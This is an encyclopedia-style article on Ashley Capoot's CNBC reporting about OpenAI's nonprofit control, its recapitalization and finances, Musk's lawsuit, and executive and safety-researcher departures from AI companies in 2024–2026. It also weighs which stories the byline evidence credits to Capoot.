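# Ashley Capoot's CNBC reporting on OpenAI's governance and on departures from AI companies

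## Ashley Capoot's career and the record of their CNBC articles

Ashley Capoot is a technology reporter at CNBC, the American business news channel and website. Capoot covers artificial intelligence and the companies that build it, chiefly OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Capoot joined CNBC in July 2022, covered health technology and breaking news for several years, and began covering AI companies in May 2025. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a charity still controls its business, so who owns the company, who runs it and who has left it were already business news when Capoot began covering them.

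This account of Capoot's work relies on byline records and Capoot's own summaries, not on the text of the articles. A byline record is an author's own post, a reference list or a headline index that shows who wrote an article. These sources usually show what Capoot wrote about, when, and what the main news was, but they don't show whom Capoot interviewed, which documents Capoot read or how fully a story reported a company's reply.

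### From digital associate to AI reporter

Capoot graduated from Northwestern University in June 2022 with a degree in journalism and international studies. Before graduating, they interned at the Chicago Tribune, NBC News and the *TODAY* show, held editorial roles at STITCH Magazine and reported for the student paper. They also investigated immigration policy at The Washington Post through the Medill Investigative Lab, a programme of Northwestern's journalism school.

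Capoot first worked at CNBC for a summer, as a digital associate in its digital rotation programme. CNBC made the job permanent in September, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jeff McCracken, then managing editor of CNBC.com, told staff in a memo that Capoot would be an associate reporter covering "technology and general news", such as Twitter's latest changes and large moves in Meta's share price. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, published the memo and said in a separate notice that Capoot would be on the tech and weekend news team, mainly covering breaking news.

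On 21 February 2025, Chris Roush (2025) noted in *CNBC promotes Capoot to reporter* that CNBC had promoted Capoot to a reporter position covering health technology and breaking technology news. On 27 May, Roush (2025) wrote in *CNBC reporter Capoot adding AI coverage* that Capoot would also cover OpenAI, Anthropic and other major AI companies. Health technology remained part of Capoot's assignment through the summer.

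Capoot began covering AI full time in September. In a Bluesky post on 15 September, Capoot (2025) announced the "first official day" as CNBC's AI reporter and said that there was still a great deal to learn, that tips were welcome and that the job would mean more time in the San Francisco Bay Area. In November, Capoot was preparing to attend NeurIPS, a large annual AI research conference, for the first time and invited researchers and engineers to meet there.

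In December, Roush (2025) announced in *CNBC promotes Capoot to tech reporter* that Capoot had been promoted to technology reporter covering AI and companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The notice gives Capoot's previous post as associate reporter, although Roush had announced a promotion to reporter in February. It also doesn't mention the move to AI in September. CNBC may have changed the assignment in February and the formal grade only in December, or one of the notices may be loosely worded. Neither possibility affects the dates of Capoot's beats, because Capoot's own post gives the start of the AI job.

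### Health technology and earnings

Much of Capoot's earlier work was about medicine and the companies that sell technology for it. Capoot wrote about brain implants, which pick up signals from the nervous system and pass them to a computer, and about AI software that drafts a doctor's notes from a conversation with a patient. Capoot also covered breaking news, including the quarterly earnings of companies such as the data-analysis company Palantir and the computer maker Dell.

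In the early summer of 2025, Capoot's health coverage was largely business news. Capoot followed the initial public offering of Omada Health, which treats chronic illness remotely. In late May the company sought a market value of up to $1.1 billion. On 5 June it priced its 7.9 million shares at $19 each, in the middle of the expected range, for a total of about $150 million. A week later Capoot and a colleague, Annie Palmer, reported that Amazon was reorganizing its health business into six divisions after several executives had left. In August Capoot covered the appointment of Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive of X, to run eMed, a digital health company in the GLP-1 drug market.

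Capoot published two longer pieces in the last weeks of the health beat. One, published on 16 August, profiled Judy Faulkner, the 82-year-old founder and chief executive of Epic Systems, a large maker of health-care software. Faulkner rarely gives interviews. Capoot opened the profile with three of Faulkner's rules for the company: it should not go public, it should not acquire or be acquired, and its software must work. Faulkner had run Epic for 46 years and had a detailed succession plan, so the profile was partly about who controls a company after its founder leaves.

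The other was a scoop about a lawsuit against Verily, a health technology subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A former executive alleged that Verily had used the health data of more than 25,000 patients without authorization in research, marketing campaigns, press releases and conference presentations. That would have breached HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Verily had hired the executive in 2020 as chief commercial officer of Onduo, its diabetes and hypertension business. Both the headline and the post attribute the claim to the executive, but neither includes Verily's response, so, as often happens with summaries, a reader can't tell how well the claim stood up.

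Capoot posted the Verily story on 11 September 2025 and a post on OpenAI's plans for its nonprofit parent less than eight hours later. For about four months, Capoot had been covering both health companies and AI companies, including a product launch at OpenAI and a lawsuit against Anthropic. The mix of subjects changed after 15 September. Capoot wrote about Anthropic's agreement to supply Claude to more than 470,000 employees of the consulting firm Deloitte, which was Anthropic's largest deployment to a business customer, and about Anthropic's small, cheaper model Claude Haiku 4.5. In late October, Capoot wrote about retail, travel and construction businesses that were struggling with tariffs and cautious consumers while spending on AI lifted the wider economy.

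### The beat beside OpenAI's history

Many of the best-known events in OpenAI's recent history happened before Capoot was assigned to cover the company. The table shows the dates of these events alongside those of Capoot's assignments.

| Date | Event at OpenAI | Capoot's assignment at CNBC |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | Technology and general news |
| November 2023 | The board removes chief executive Sam Altman, who returns within days | Technology and breaking news |
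| March 2024 | Three new directors join the board and Altman regains a seat | Technology and breaking news |
| Spring 2024 | Several safety researchers leave | Technology and breaking news |
| June 2025 | Annual recurring revenue reaches $10 billion | Health technology, breaking news and AI companies |
| August 2025 | Release of the GPT-5 model | Health technology, breaking news and AI companies |
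| 11 September 2025 | OpenAI sets out the nonprofit's future stake in the company | Health technology, breaking news and AI companies |
| October 2025 | OpenAI changes its ownership structure | AI |
| 2026 | Trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI | AI |

The board crisis ended about eighteen months before Capoot began covering AI. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, reported the formal reinstatement on 29 November 2023, and OpenAI (2024) announced the enlarged board on 8 March 2024. The safety researchers who departed that spring also left before Capoot changed beats.

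Capoot's job included breaking technology news from 2022, so the dates alone do not rule out that they covered Altman's removal in 2023. Bylines are better evidence, and Capoot has no known byline on a story about that crisis or the 2024 departures. Rohan Goswami and Jordan Novet wrote the article that NBC News ran on 19 November 2023 about investors pressing for Altman's return. Hayden Field wrote CNBC's May 2024 article in which Helen Toner, a former director, explained why the board had acted.

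No known record credits Capoot with coverage of the Musk trial either. Capoot's beat cannot explain this absence, because Capoot was covering AI full time by then. A newsroom may send a legal or general reporter to court, and reporters often contribute to stories published under someone else's byline. The lack of a byline is a good reason not to credit Capoot with the coverage, but it is weak evidence that Capoot had no part in it.

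### Posts, reposts and shared bylines

Capoot's Bluesky account is the most complete record of their 2025 bylines, but some posts are better evidence of authorship than others. The clearest are those in which Capoot describes doing the reporting, which are hard to read as recommendations of someone else's work. In October, introducing a story on AI-generated videos of copyrighted characters, Capoot wrote of getting access to Sora, OpenAI's video app, and generating some familiar faces. In November, Capoot described sitting down with Dennis Cinelli, the finance chief of the data-labelling company Scale AI, for his first interview since joining in 2022.

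Most of Capoot's other posts open with a label such as "New", "Scoop" or "Exclusive", followed by a summary and a link to CNBC. Reporters commonly announce their own stories this way, so it is reasonable to treat these as Capoot's, though such posts can leave out a co-author. Authorship is less certain when a post has only a comment above a link. On 14 July, for example, Capoot wrote "The twists keep coming!" above a link to a story about the startup Cognition buying Windsurf, an AI coding company. Capoot may well have written the story, but the wording of the post isn't enough to be sure.

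Capoot named Annie Palmer as co-author of the Amazon story, and a colleague credited Capoot as co-author of a 4 June story about Reddit suing Anthropic for breach of contract. Both belong among Capoot's articles, but it would be a mistake to attribute a particular interview or finding in them to Capoot alone, because a shared byline doesn't show how the reporters divided the work.

A repost shows Capoot's followers another account's post, so it is evidence that Capoot worked on a story only if the original post names Capoot. The Reddit story reached Capoot's page as a repost of a colleague's post that named Capoot, and a post that Capoot reposted in late May credited Capoot with the story on Omada's planned share sale. Where the original post does not name Capoot, the repost shows only interest in the story. For example, the post Capoot reposted on 14 July, about Meta's plans for very large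 AI computing clusters, named no reporter.

The case that matters most for OpenAI is a story of 9 June 2025. CNBC reported, citing a company spokesperson, that OpenAI had reached $10 billion in annual recurring revenue less than three years after launching ChatGPT. Annual recurring revenue measures the income a company can expect over a year from subscriptions and other repeat payments. Capoot only reposted the story, but a reader of Capoot's page could easily take it for Capoot's own, because the post calls it an exclusive and it concerns a company Capoot had just begun to cover. The original post names only one reporter, Kate Rooney, introduced with "w/", which implies that Rooney wrote the story with whoever posted it. The figure is part of CNBC's reporting on OpenAI, but there is no basis for calling it Capoot's without a byline record that names Capoot.

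## OpenAI's control, ownership and finances

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that took that name in October 2025, controls the for-profit company OpenAI Group PBC but owns less than half of it. The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), which means its charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can remove them at any time. Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime backer, owns slightly more of the company than the foundation does but has no such power over the board.

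The arrangement arose because OpenAI was short of money. Its founders and early backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the nonprofit had received only $133 million by 2021. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm whose investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that year and held a minority stake without votes. Long before AI became their beat, Capoot had a byline on CNBC's 23 January 2023 story about Microsoft's next multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

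### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to do this without warning. But 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign, Microsoft offered Altman and several colleagues a research team of their own, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was chief executive again five days after the dismissal. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

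A law firm then investigated and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had lost their seats, said Altman had withheld information from the board and inaccurately described the company's safety processes. The directors clearly had the power to remove Altman, but they could not make his removal last once staff and investors opposed it. This was partly why later plans for OpenAI's structure drew attention.

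### Capoot's report of 11 September 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business and give the nonprofit shares instead. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, and Altman proposed a smaller reorganization that left the nonprofit in charge.

Capoot reported on 11 September that, under the smaller plan, the nonprofit parent would continue to oversee the company and would own a stake worth more than $100 billion. OpenAI had also signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with Microsoft about the next phase of their partnership.

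Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, published the company's own account, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025), the same day. It gave the same figure for the stake and also called the memorandum non-binding, so Capoot's summary is accurate on both points. However, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit would keep "control", while Capoot wrote of "oversight". A body that controls a company can choose its directors and, through them, its managers, whereas one with oversight may only be able to inspect and advise.

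Taylor also wrote in the conditional, because the stake depended on a recapitalization that had not yet happened. The recapitalization would exchange OpenAI's old profit-sharing interests for ordinary shares in a PBC. Capoot wrote that the nonprofit "will" own the stake, although OpenAI still had to sign a final contract with Microsoft and was in talks with the two attorneys general. Her firmer wording is less of a problem because CNBC's headline attributed the claim to OpenAI.

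Capoot's summary does not mention safety, though the full article may. Taylor wrote that the new company's charter and governance would require all safety decisions to follow OpenAI's mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI, OpenAI means AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Taylor did not explain who would make safety decisions or what would happen if directors and managers disagreed about one.

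| Subject | Capoot's summary, 11 September | OpenAI's statement, 11 September | Final terms, 28 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's authority | Continued oversight | Control of the PBC | Control, with the right to appoint and remove directors |
| Nonprofit's stake | More than $100 billion | More than $100 billion | About 26%, worth $130 billion |
| Microsoft | Non-binding memorandum | Non-binding memorandum | Signed agreement and a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion |
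| Safety | Not mentioned | Mission to guide safety decisions | Nonprofit committee can stop a release |

Other outlets paid more attention to investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) described the talks with Microsoft as painful and nearly finished. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s nonprofit parent set to receive $100B+ stake in for-profit arm* (2025), OpenAI also proposed removing the caps on investors' profits, which might make it easier to raise money. The Japanese investment company SoftBank had agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, and nearly half of its investment reportedly depended on the restructuring.

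Neither Taylor nor Capoot's summary gave the nonprofit's stake as a percentage. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in a share sale that closed in October, so a $100 billion stake would be 20% of the company. At the $300 billion valuation of the April 2025 funding round, it would have been a third. Even with a third of the shares, the nonprofit could not outvote the other shareholders if each share carried one vote. Its control therefore had to come from a separate right to choose directors, which the size of its stake did not establish.

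### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October. CNBC's story that day carried Capoot's byline, and its headline presented the deal as solidifying Microsoft's position as a major shareholder. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Microsoft received roughly 27% of the company, worth $135 billion, and the nonprofit's stake was worth $130 billion. Microsoft's stake implies a total value of about $500 billion, which puts the nonprofit's share at about 26%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

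The agreement also changed what would happen if OpenAI built AGI. Previously, the nonprofit's board could in effect end the partnership with Microsoft by deciding that OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the new terms, a panel of independent experts had to verify any such decision. Fortune reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its access to OpenAI's technology would run through 2032 and include any AGI models. The nonprofit's board thus lost the power to cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, on its own, but it kept the right to appoint the company's directors. The two companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

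Microsoft made concessions too, giving up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. But OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services from Microsoft. Fortune also reported that the deal lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the 2019 partnership.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before they agreed not to oppose the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware said that OpenAI had promised to keep the nonprofit in control, with the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The nonprofit's board would also keep a Safety and Security Committee that could oversee the development of OpenAI's technology and stop the release of a new product. Rob Bonta of California told Fortune that his office had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment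 that OpenAI would stay in the state.

These conditions are much more specific than Taylor's September statement because they give a named committee blocking power. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, chairs the committee. Capoot has no known byline on a story about it.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 is a weak counterexample, because the board had to reverse it within days.

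Directors who sit on the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company have to supervise decisions they helped to make. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board. In April 2026, only one nonprofit director was not on the company's board.

### New investors and smaller shares

OpenAI has since sold shares to new investors, which reduced the percentages agreed in October. In the spring of 2026 it closed a funding round of $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion including the new money. The new shares made up about 14% of the company, which would reduce the foundation's stake from 26% to 22.3% and Microsoft's from 27% to 23.1%. Recent figures are very close to this, with the foundation holding 22.5%, Microsoft 23.3%, and employees and other investors 54.2%.

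The foundation's stake rose in value even as its percentage fell, because the company became more valuable. At the $852 billion valuation, its 22.5% stake is worth about $192 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that at the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 0.025% of those holdings. Taylor had said in October that it would give $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's cybersecurity risks, but did not say over what period.

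Dilution does not by itself affect the foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right does not depend on how many shares the foundation holds. New investors can still ask for other benefits in return for their money. In February 2026, Capoot, Kate Rooney and Annie Palmer reported that OpenAI's models could help power Amazon's assistant Alexa as part of an investment deal, and Amazon invested $50 billion later that month. In June, Capoot and Rooney reported that the Trump administration and OpenAI were discussing a possible government stake in the company.

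### Products, deals and the need for capital

Most of Capoot's other stories on OpenAI were about its products and spending. On 7 August 2025, Capoot covered the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI made available to everyone, including free ChatGPT users. The company said the model was smarter, faster and "a lot more useful", particularly for writing, coding and health care. A year later, Capoot reported that OpenAI's advertising business, which gives it a way to earn money from free users, had reached an annualized revenue of $1 billion.

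OpenAI also earned income from businesses, with three million paying business users in June 2025. Capoot's Bluesky page has no post about that figure, so the case for crediting them with the story is weaker than it is for the GPT-5 story.

On 28 September, Capoot reported that some analysts were beginning to express concern about OpenAI's infrastructure deals, each worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Capoot's summary does not name the analysts or give their reasons, but the deals suggest some. OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years. Nvidia had announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. A supplier that finances its own customer can make demand for its products look stronger than it is, and both companies suffer if the customer's revenue falls short.

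The doubts about the Nvidia deal proved reasonable. The companies scaled the plan back, and in August 2026 they replaced it with a lease on an Ohio data centre, for which Nvidia would guarantee up to $105 billion.

A month after Capoot's story, Altman put OpenAI's total financial obligations at $1.4 trillion over the next few years. That was about 70 times the company's annualized revenue, which passed $20 billion in 2025. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion that year. In February 2026, Capoot and Rooney reported that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, which CNBC called a reset of expectations in its headline. The two totals may not cover the same commitments or the same years, so the difference between them doesn't reliably measure how much OpenAI cut.

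On 4 October, Capoot reported that experts thought Sora videos of copyrighted characters, including some from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, could be a legal problem for OpenAI. In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora as part of a deal to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney withdrew from the deal in March 2026, when OpenAI discontinued Sora.

OpenAI's need for capital has influenced its structure at every stage. It led to the for-profit arm in 2019 and the proposal to remove the profit caps in 2025, and gave SoftBank and Microsoft a strong position in the negotiations over the restructuring. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but the company's obligations are so large that it would struggle if a decision drove its investors away. The directors learned this in 2023, even though OpenAI needed far less money then.

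### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024 over its move away from a pure nonprofit. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had breached a charitable trust, a binding duty to use that money for the charity's purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to charity, remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

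OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had known this and had sued because he could not have sole control of the company. Musk had proposed taking control of OpenAI in early 2018, and the other founders had refused.

Capoot covered the trial for CNBC. Their byline is on a story about jury selection on 27 April 2026, live updates with Lora Kolodny on 30 April and a story with Jordan Novet on 11 May. Capoot and Novet reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never raised concerns with him about Microsoft's investment. The posts that document Capoot's 2025 stories could not show this coverage because they all predate the trial.

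On 18 May the jury took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year limit for his claims had passed. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, cited CNBC for the court's wording and reported that the claim against Microsoft also failed. Goldman did not name a CNBC reporter, and the known byline on CNBC's verdict coverage is Jeffrey Kopp and Kolodny, so the citation is not evidence of Capoot's work.

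Michigan Public (2026) reported that the jury had sidestepped the central questions in the case. The verdict does not establish whether OpenAI's founders kept their promises. The trial also did not test OpenAI's safety record, because the judge had ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside its scope. In a social media post quoted in PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

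The testimony may matter more to investors than the verdict. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, told the jury about the decision to dismiss Altman in 2023. According to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others. Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer, told the paper that the verdict removed the largest legal threat to a share listing but that the evidence about OpenAI's governance would remain.

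In October 2025, Altman called a listing OpenAI's most likely path, given how much capital it would need, and in June the company confirmed that it had filed for one. In September 2026, however, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reported that Altman had called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) also gave safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, as the reason. Until it lists, OpenAI has to raise capital privately, from investors and suppliers who can negotiate their own terms.

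## People leaving and joining AI companies

Disagreements over safety and commercial priorities also led staff to leave OpenAI. Many of its safety researchers left in 2024, before Capoot began covering AI companies, and Capoot has no known byline on those departures. Those departures are background to Capoot's 2025 story about the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI. Several of Capoot's other stories that year were about startups whose leaders had left for Meta or Google.

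### The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024

Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led its superalignment team with Jan Leike. The team worked on ways to control AI systems more capable than humans. Both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever had helped dismiss Altman six months earlier but left without public criticism. He called OpenAI's progress miraculous in his farewell post, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026).

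Leike was much blunter. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had failed to give the team the computing power it had promised, which supports his most specific complaint.

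Altman and Brockman replied the next day. They said OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and that they would accept delaying a model's release until it met the company's "safety bar". OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Axios wrote that the exits might point to a wider split inside OpenAI, but were at least as likely to be the last dissent from its strategy of moving fast.

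Fortune (2024) listed William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner as others who had already left OpenAI. The company had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Lawfare reported that Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, said he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Cullen O'Keefe also left that team.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) includes an August interview with Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April. He said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of future AGI systems and only about 16 remained. He said the departures were not coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up". This is one critic's estimate, and he could not speak for everyone who resigned. The figures do not measure how much safety work OpenAI lost overall, because they exclude employees who worked on the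 safety of existing models and because some former superalignment team members had moved to other teams where they could do similar research. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risk was crucial.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready they were for AGI, left that October for somewhat different reasons. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives his main reasons as independence from the industry, time for other research and more freedom to publish. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree. He also advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. OpenAI split up his AGI Readiness team, and some of the team's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

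### Sutskever and Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in June 2024. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Gross became chief executive. SSI intended to build a safe AI system more capable than humans without the distraction of revenue targets and commercial products.

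On 3 July 2025, Capoot reported that Sutskever would take over as chief executive of SSI after Meta had "poached" Gross. In a message to SSI's staff and investors published the same day, Sutskever wrote that Gross had officially left on 29 June and that Levy was now president (SSI, 2025). The technical team would "continue" to report to Sutskever, so the change of chief executive affected the research less than the running of the company.

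Capoot and Sutskever agree about who took over but describe Gross's departure differently. Capoot's word "poached" suggests that Meta's offer drew him away. Sutskever did not mention Meta and wrote that Gross's time at SSI "has been winding down", which suggests a gradual exit. Both accounts could be true, since Gross may have been reducing his role while negotiating with Meta.

Calcalist's *I expect miracles* gives some support to Capoot's wording. It reported that Meta had tried to buy SSI, failed, and then hired Gross and his investment partner, Nat Friedman. In his message, Sutskever referred to rumours that companies wanted to acquire SSI and said the company was "focused on seeing our work through". Gross praised the SSI team in his farewell and predicted that "miracles" would follow. A rival's offer is therefore a better explanation for Gross's exit than a dispute over safety.

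Meta may also have gained a small interest in SSI, which it had been unable to buy. Calcalist cited reports that Meta was acquiring a stake in NFDG, the venture fund that Gross and Friedman ran. NFDG had joined SSI's $1 billion funding round in September 2024. If Meta's stake covered the fund's existing investments, it would have included part of NFDG's holding in SSI.

SSI kept raising money after Gross left, and by July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia had just invested in SSI and agreed to a deal that would increase SSI's computing power roughly tenfold. Nvidia said it had seen SSI's unpublished research and that the company had reached significant milestones. But Nvidia was now both an investor and a supplier, and SSI had not released a notable model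 or paper that outsiders could judge. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might be close to showing its product.

### Hiring a startup's leaders without buying the startup

A company that buys a startup normally takes on its whole staff, its contracts and its debts. If it mainly wants a few people, it can hire them directly without buying the rest of the business. The startup's investors may object, because those people were much of what they had paid for. The hiring company can compensate them by buying a minority stake in the startup or licensing its technology. Such a deal can be faster than a takeover and may attract less attention from competition authorities, although they can still investigate it.

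The remaining employees then work for a company with new leaders and, often, a less certain future. Their shares may lose value if customers or investors believed mainly in the people who left. SSI was unusually well placed because its chief scientist stayed and became chief executive.

Google hired the chief executive and several other senior employees of Windsurf, an AI coding company. Days later, another AI startup, Cognition, announced that it was acquiring Windsurf. Capoot shared CNBC's story about the purchase on 14 July 2025 but may not have written it. The sale quickly gave Windsurf's remaining staff a new owner, but it does not show how many of them kept their jobs or what their shares were worth.

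Two days later Capoot reported that Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, was cutting 14% of its staff. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale a few weeks earlier and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, along with other top employees. Calcalist reported that Meta got nearly half of Scale for the money, which implies that the whole company was worth about $29 billion. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer, and Gross and Friedman were expected to work closely with him.

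The order of events suggests that the investment contributed to the job cuts, but Capoot's summary does not give Scale's reasons. One possible reason is that Meta's AI competitors would be less willing to share their data and plans with a supplier that Meta partly owned. Scale may also have needed to cut costs for reasons that predated the deal.

In Capoot's interview of 4 November, Cinelli, Scale's finance chief, said the company was "alive and well". In its headline, CNBC called the months since the deal "rocky" and reported that Cinelli insisted Scale was not a "zombie company", meaning one that keeps operating after losing most of its prospects. A finance chief has good reason to reassure customers and staff, so figures for revenue and lost customers would be better evidence, but Capoot's summary includes neither.

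### Evidence about why people leave

A person's next job is often weak evidence of why they left the last one. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic. They could be counted as employees lost to a rival or as people who left over safety. The second description is more informative for Leike, because he publicly described the disagreement and its effect on his team. There is less public evidence about Schulman's reasons, though Fortune wrote that he had left to focus more on safe AI.

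Sutskever is harder to classify. He founded a company devoted to safe AI, which suggests that safety mattered in his decision to leave, but he did not criticize OpenAI's safety work when he left. SiliconANGLE wrote that he had cited a "breakdown in communications" with Altman, which could refer to safety, the attempt to remove Altman, or both. If OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, he should not count as having resigned in protest, whatever he thought of its safety work.

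The evidence that a rival's offer drew someone away is stronger when the new job follows within days of the departure and the new employer has also been pursuing the company that person left. Gross's move to Meta meets both conditions. The evidence is stronger still for Wang, because Meta hired him as part of its investment in Scale.

Linda Yaccarino's exit from Elon Musk's social media platform X fits neither pattern. Capoot reported on 9 July 2025 that Yaccarino was stepping down as chief executive. Musk's chatbot Grok had repeatedly made antisemitic comments the day before, according to CNBC's summary. A chief executive's departure usually takes longer than a day to arrange, so those comments may not be why she left. Yaccarino's next job was at eMed, which was not a competitor of X.

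An internal memo that eliminates a job or changes who reports to whom is good evidence that a departure was part of a reorganization. It still may not explain why the person left, since someone can leave because they think the new structure is worse for safety.

### OpenAI's departures in 2026

Many senior people left OpenAI or changed jobs there between April and August 2026. Capoot was covering the company at the time, but no known byline record shows which stories about these moves, if any, Capoot wrote.

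| Date | Person and role | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Moved to special projects |
| 3 April | Fidji Simo, head of AGI deployment | Began medical leave |
| 17 April | Kevin Weil, head of OpenAI for Science, and Bill Peebles, head of Sora | Left during a reorganization of OpenAI's products |
| June | Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales | Left for the second time, after five months back |
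| July | Fidji Simo | Left the executive role for health reasons and became an adviser |
| July | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | Resigned five months after OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team |
| July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams |
| 10 August (reported) | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | Left without a public announcement |
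| 11 August | Brad Lightcap | Left to "start something new" |
| 13 August (reported) | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | Reportedly left to pursue other opportunities |

The April changes had several causes. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Simo was taking several weeks off because a chronic illness had returned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that Lightcap's new tasks included a joint venture with private equity firms to sell software to businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) noted that Peebles left a few weeks after OpenAI announced the end of Sora, the product he ran.

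By August, journalists disagreed about how to describe the departures. In *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, Forlini (2026) called Lightcap's exit the latest in a "string" of departures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* presented the changes as deliberate preparation for listing OpenAI's shares. One unnamed source told Axios that Brockman was building a team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, and another said that removing underperforming leaders was long overdue.

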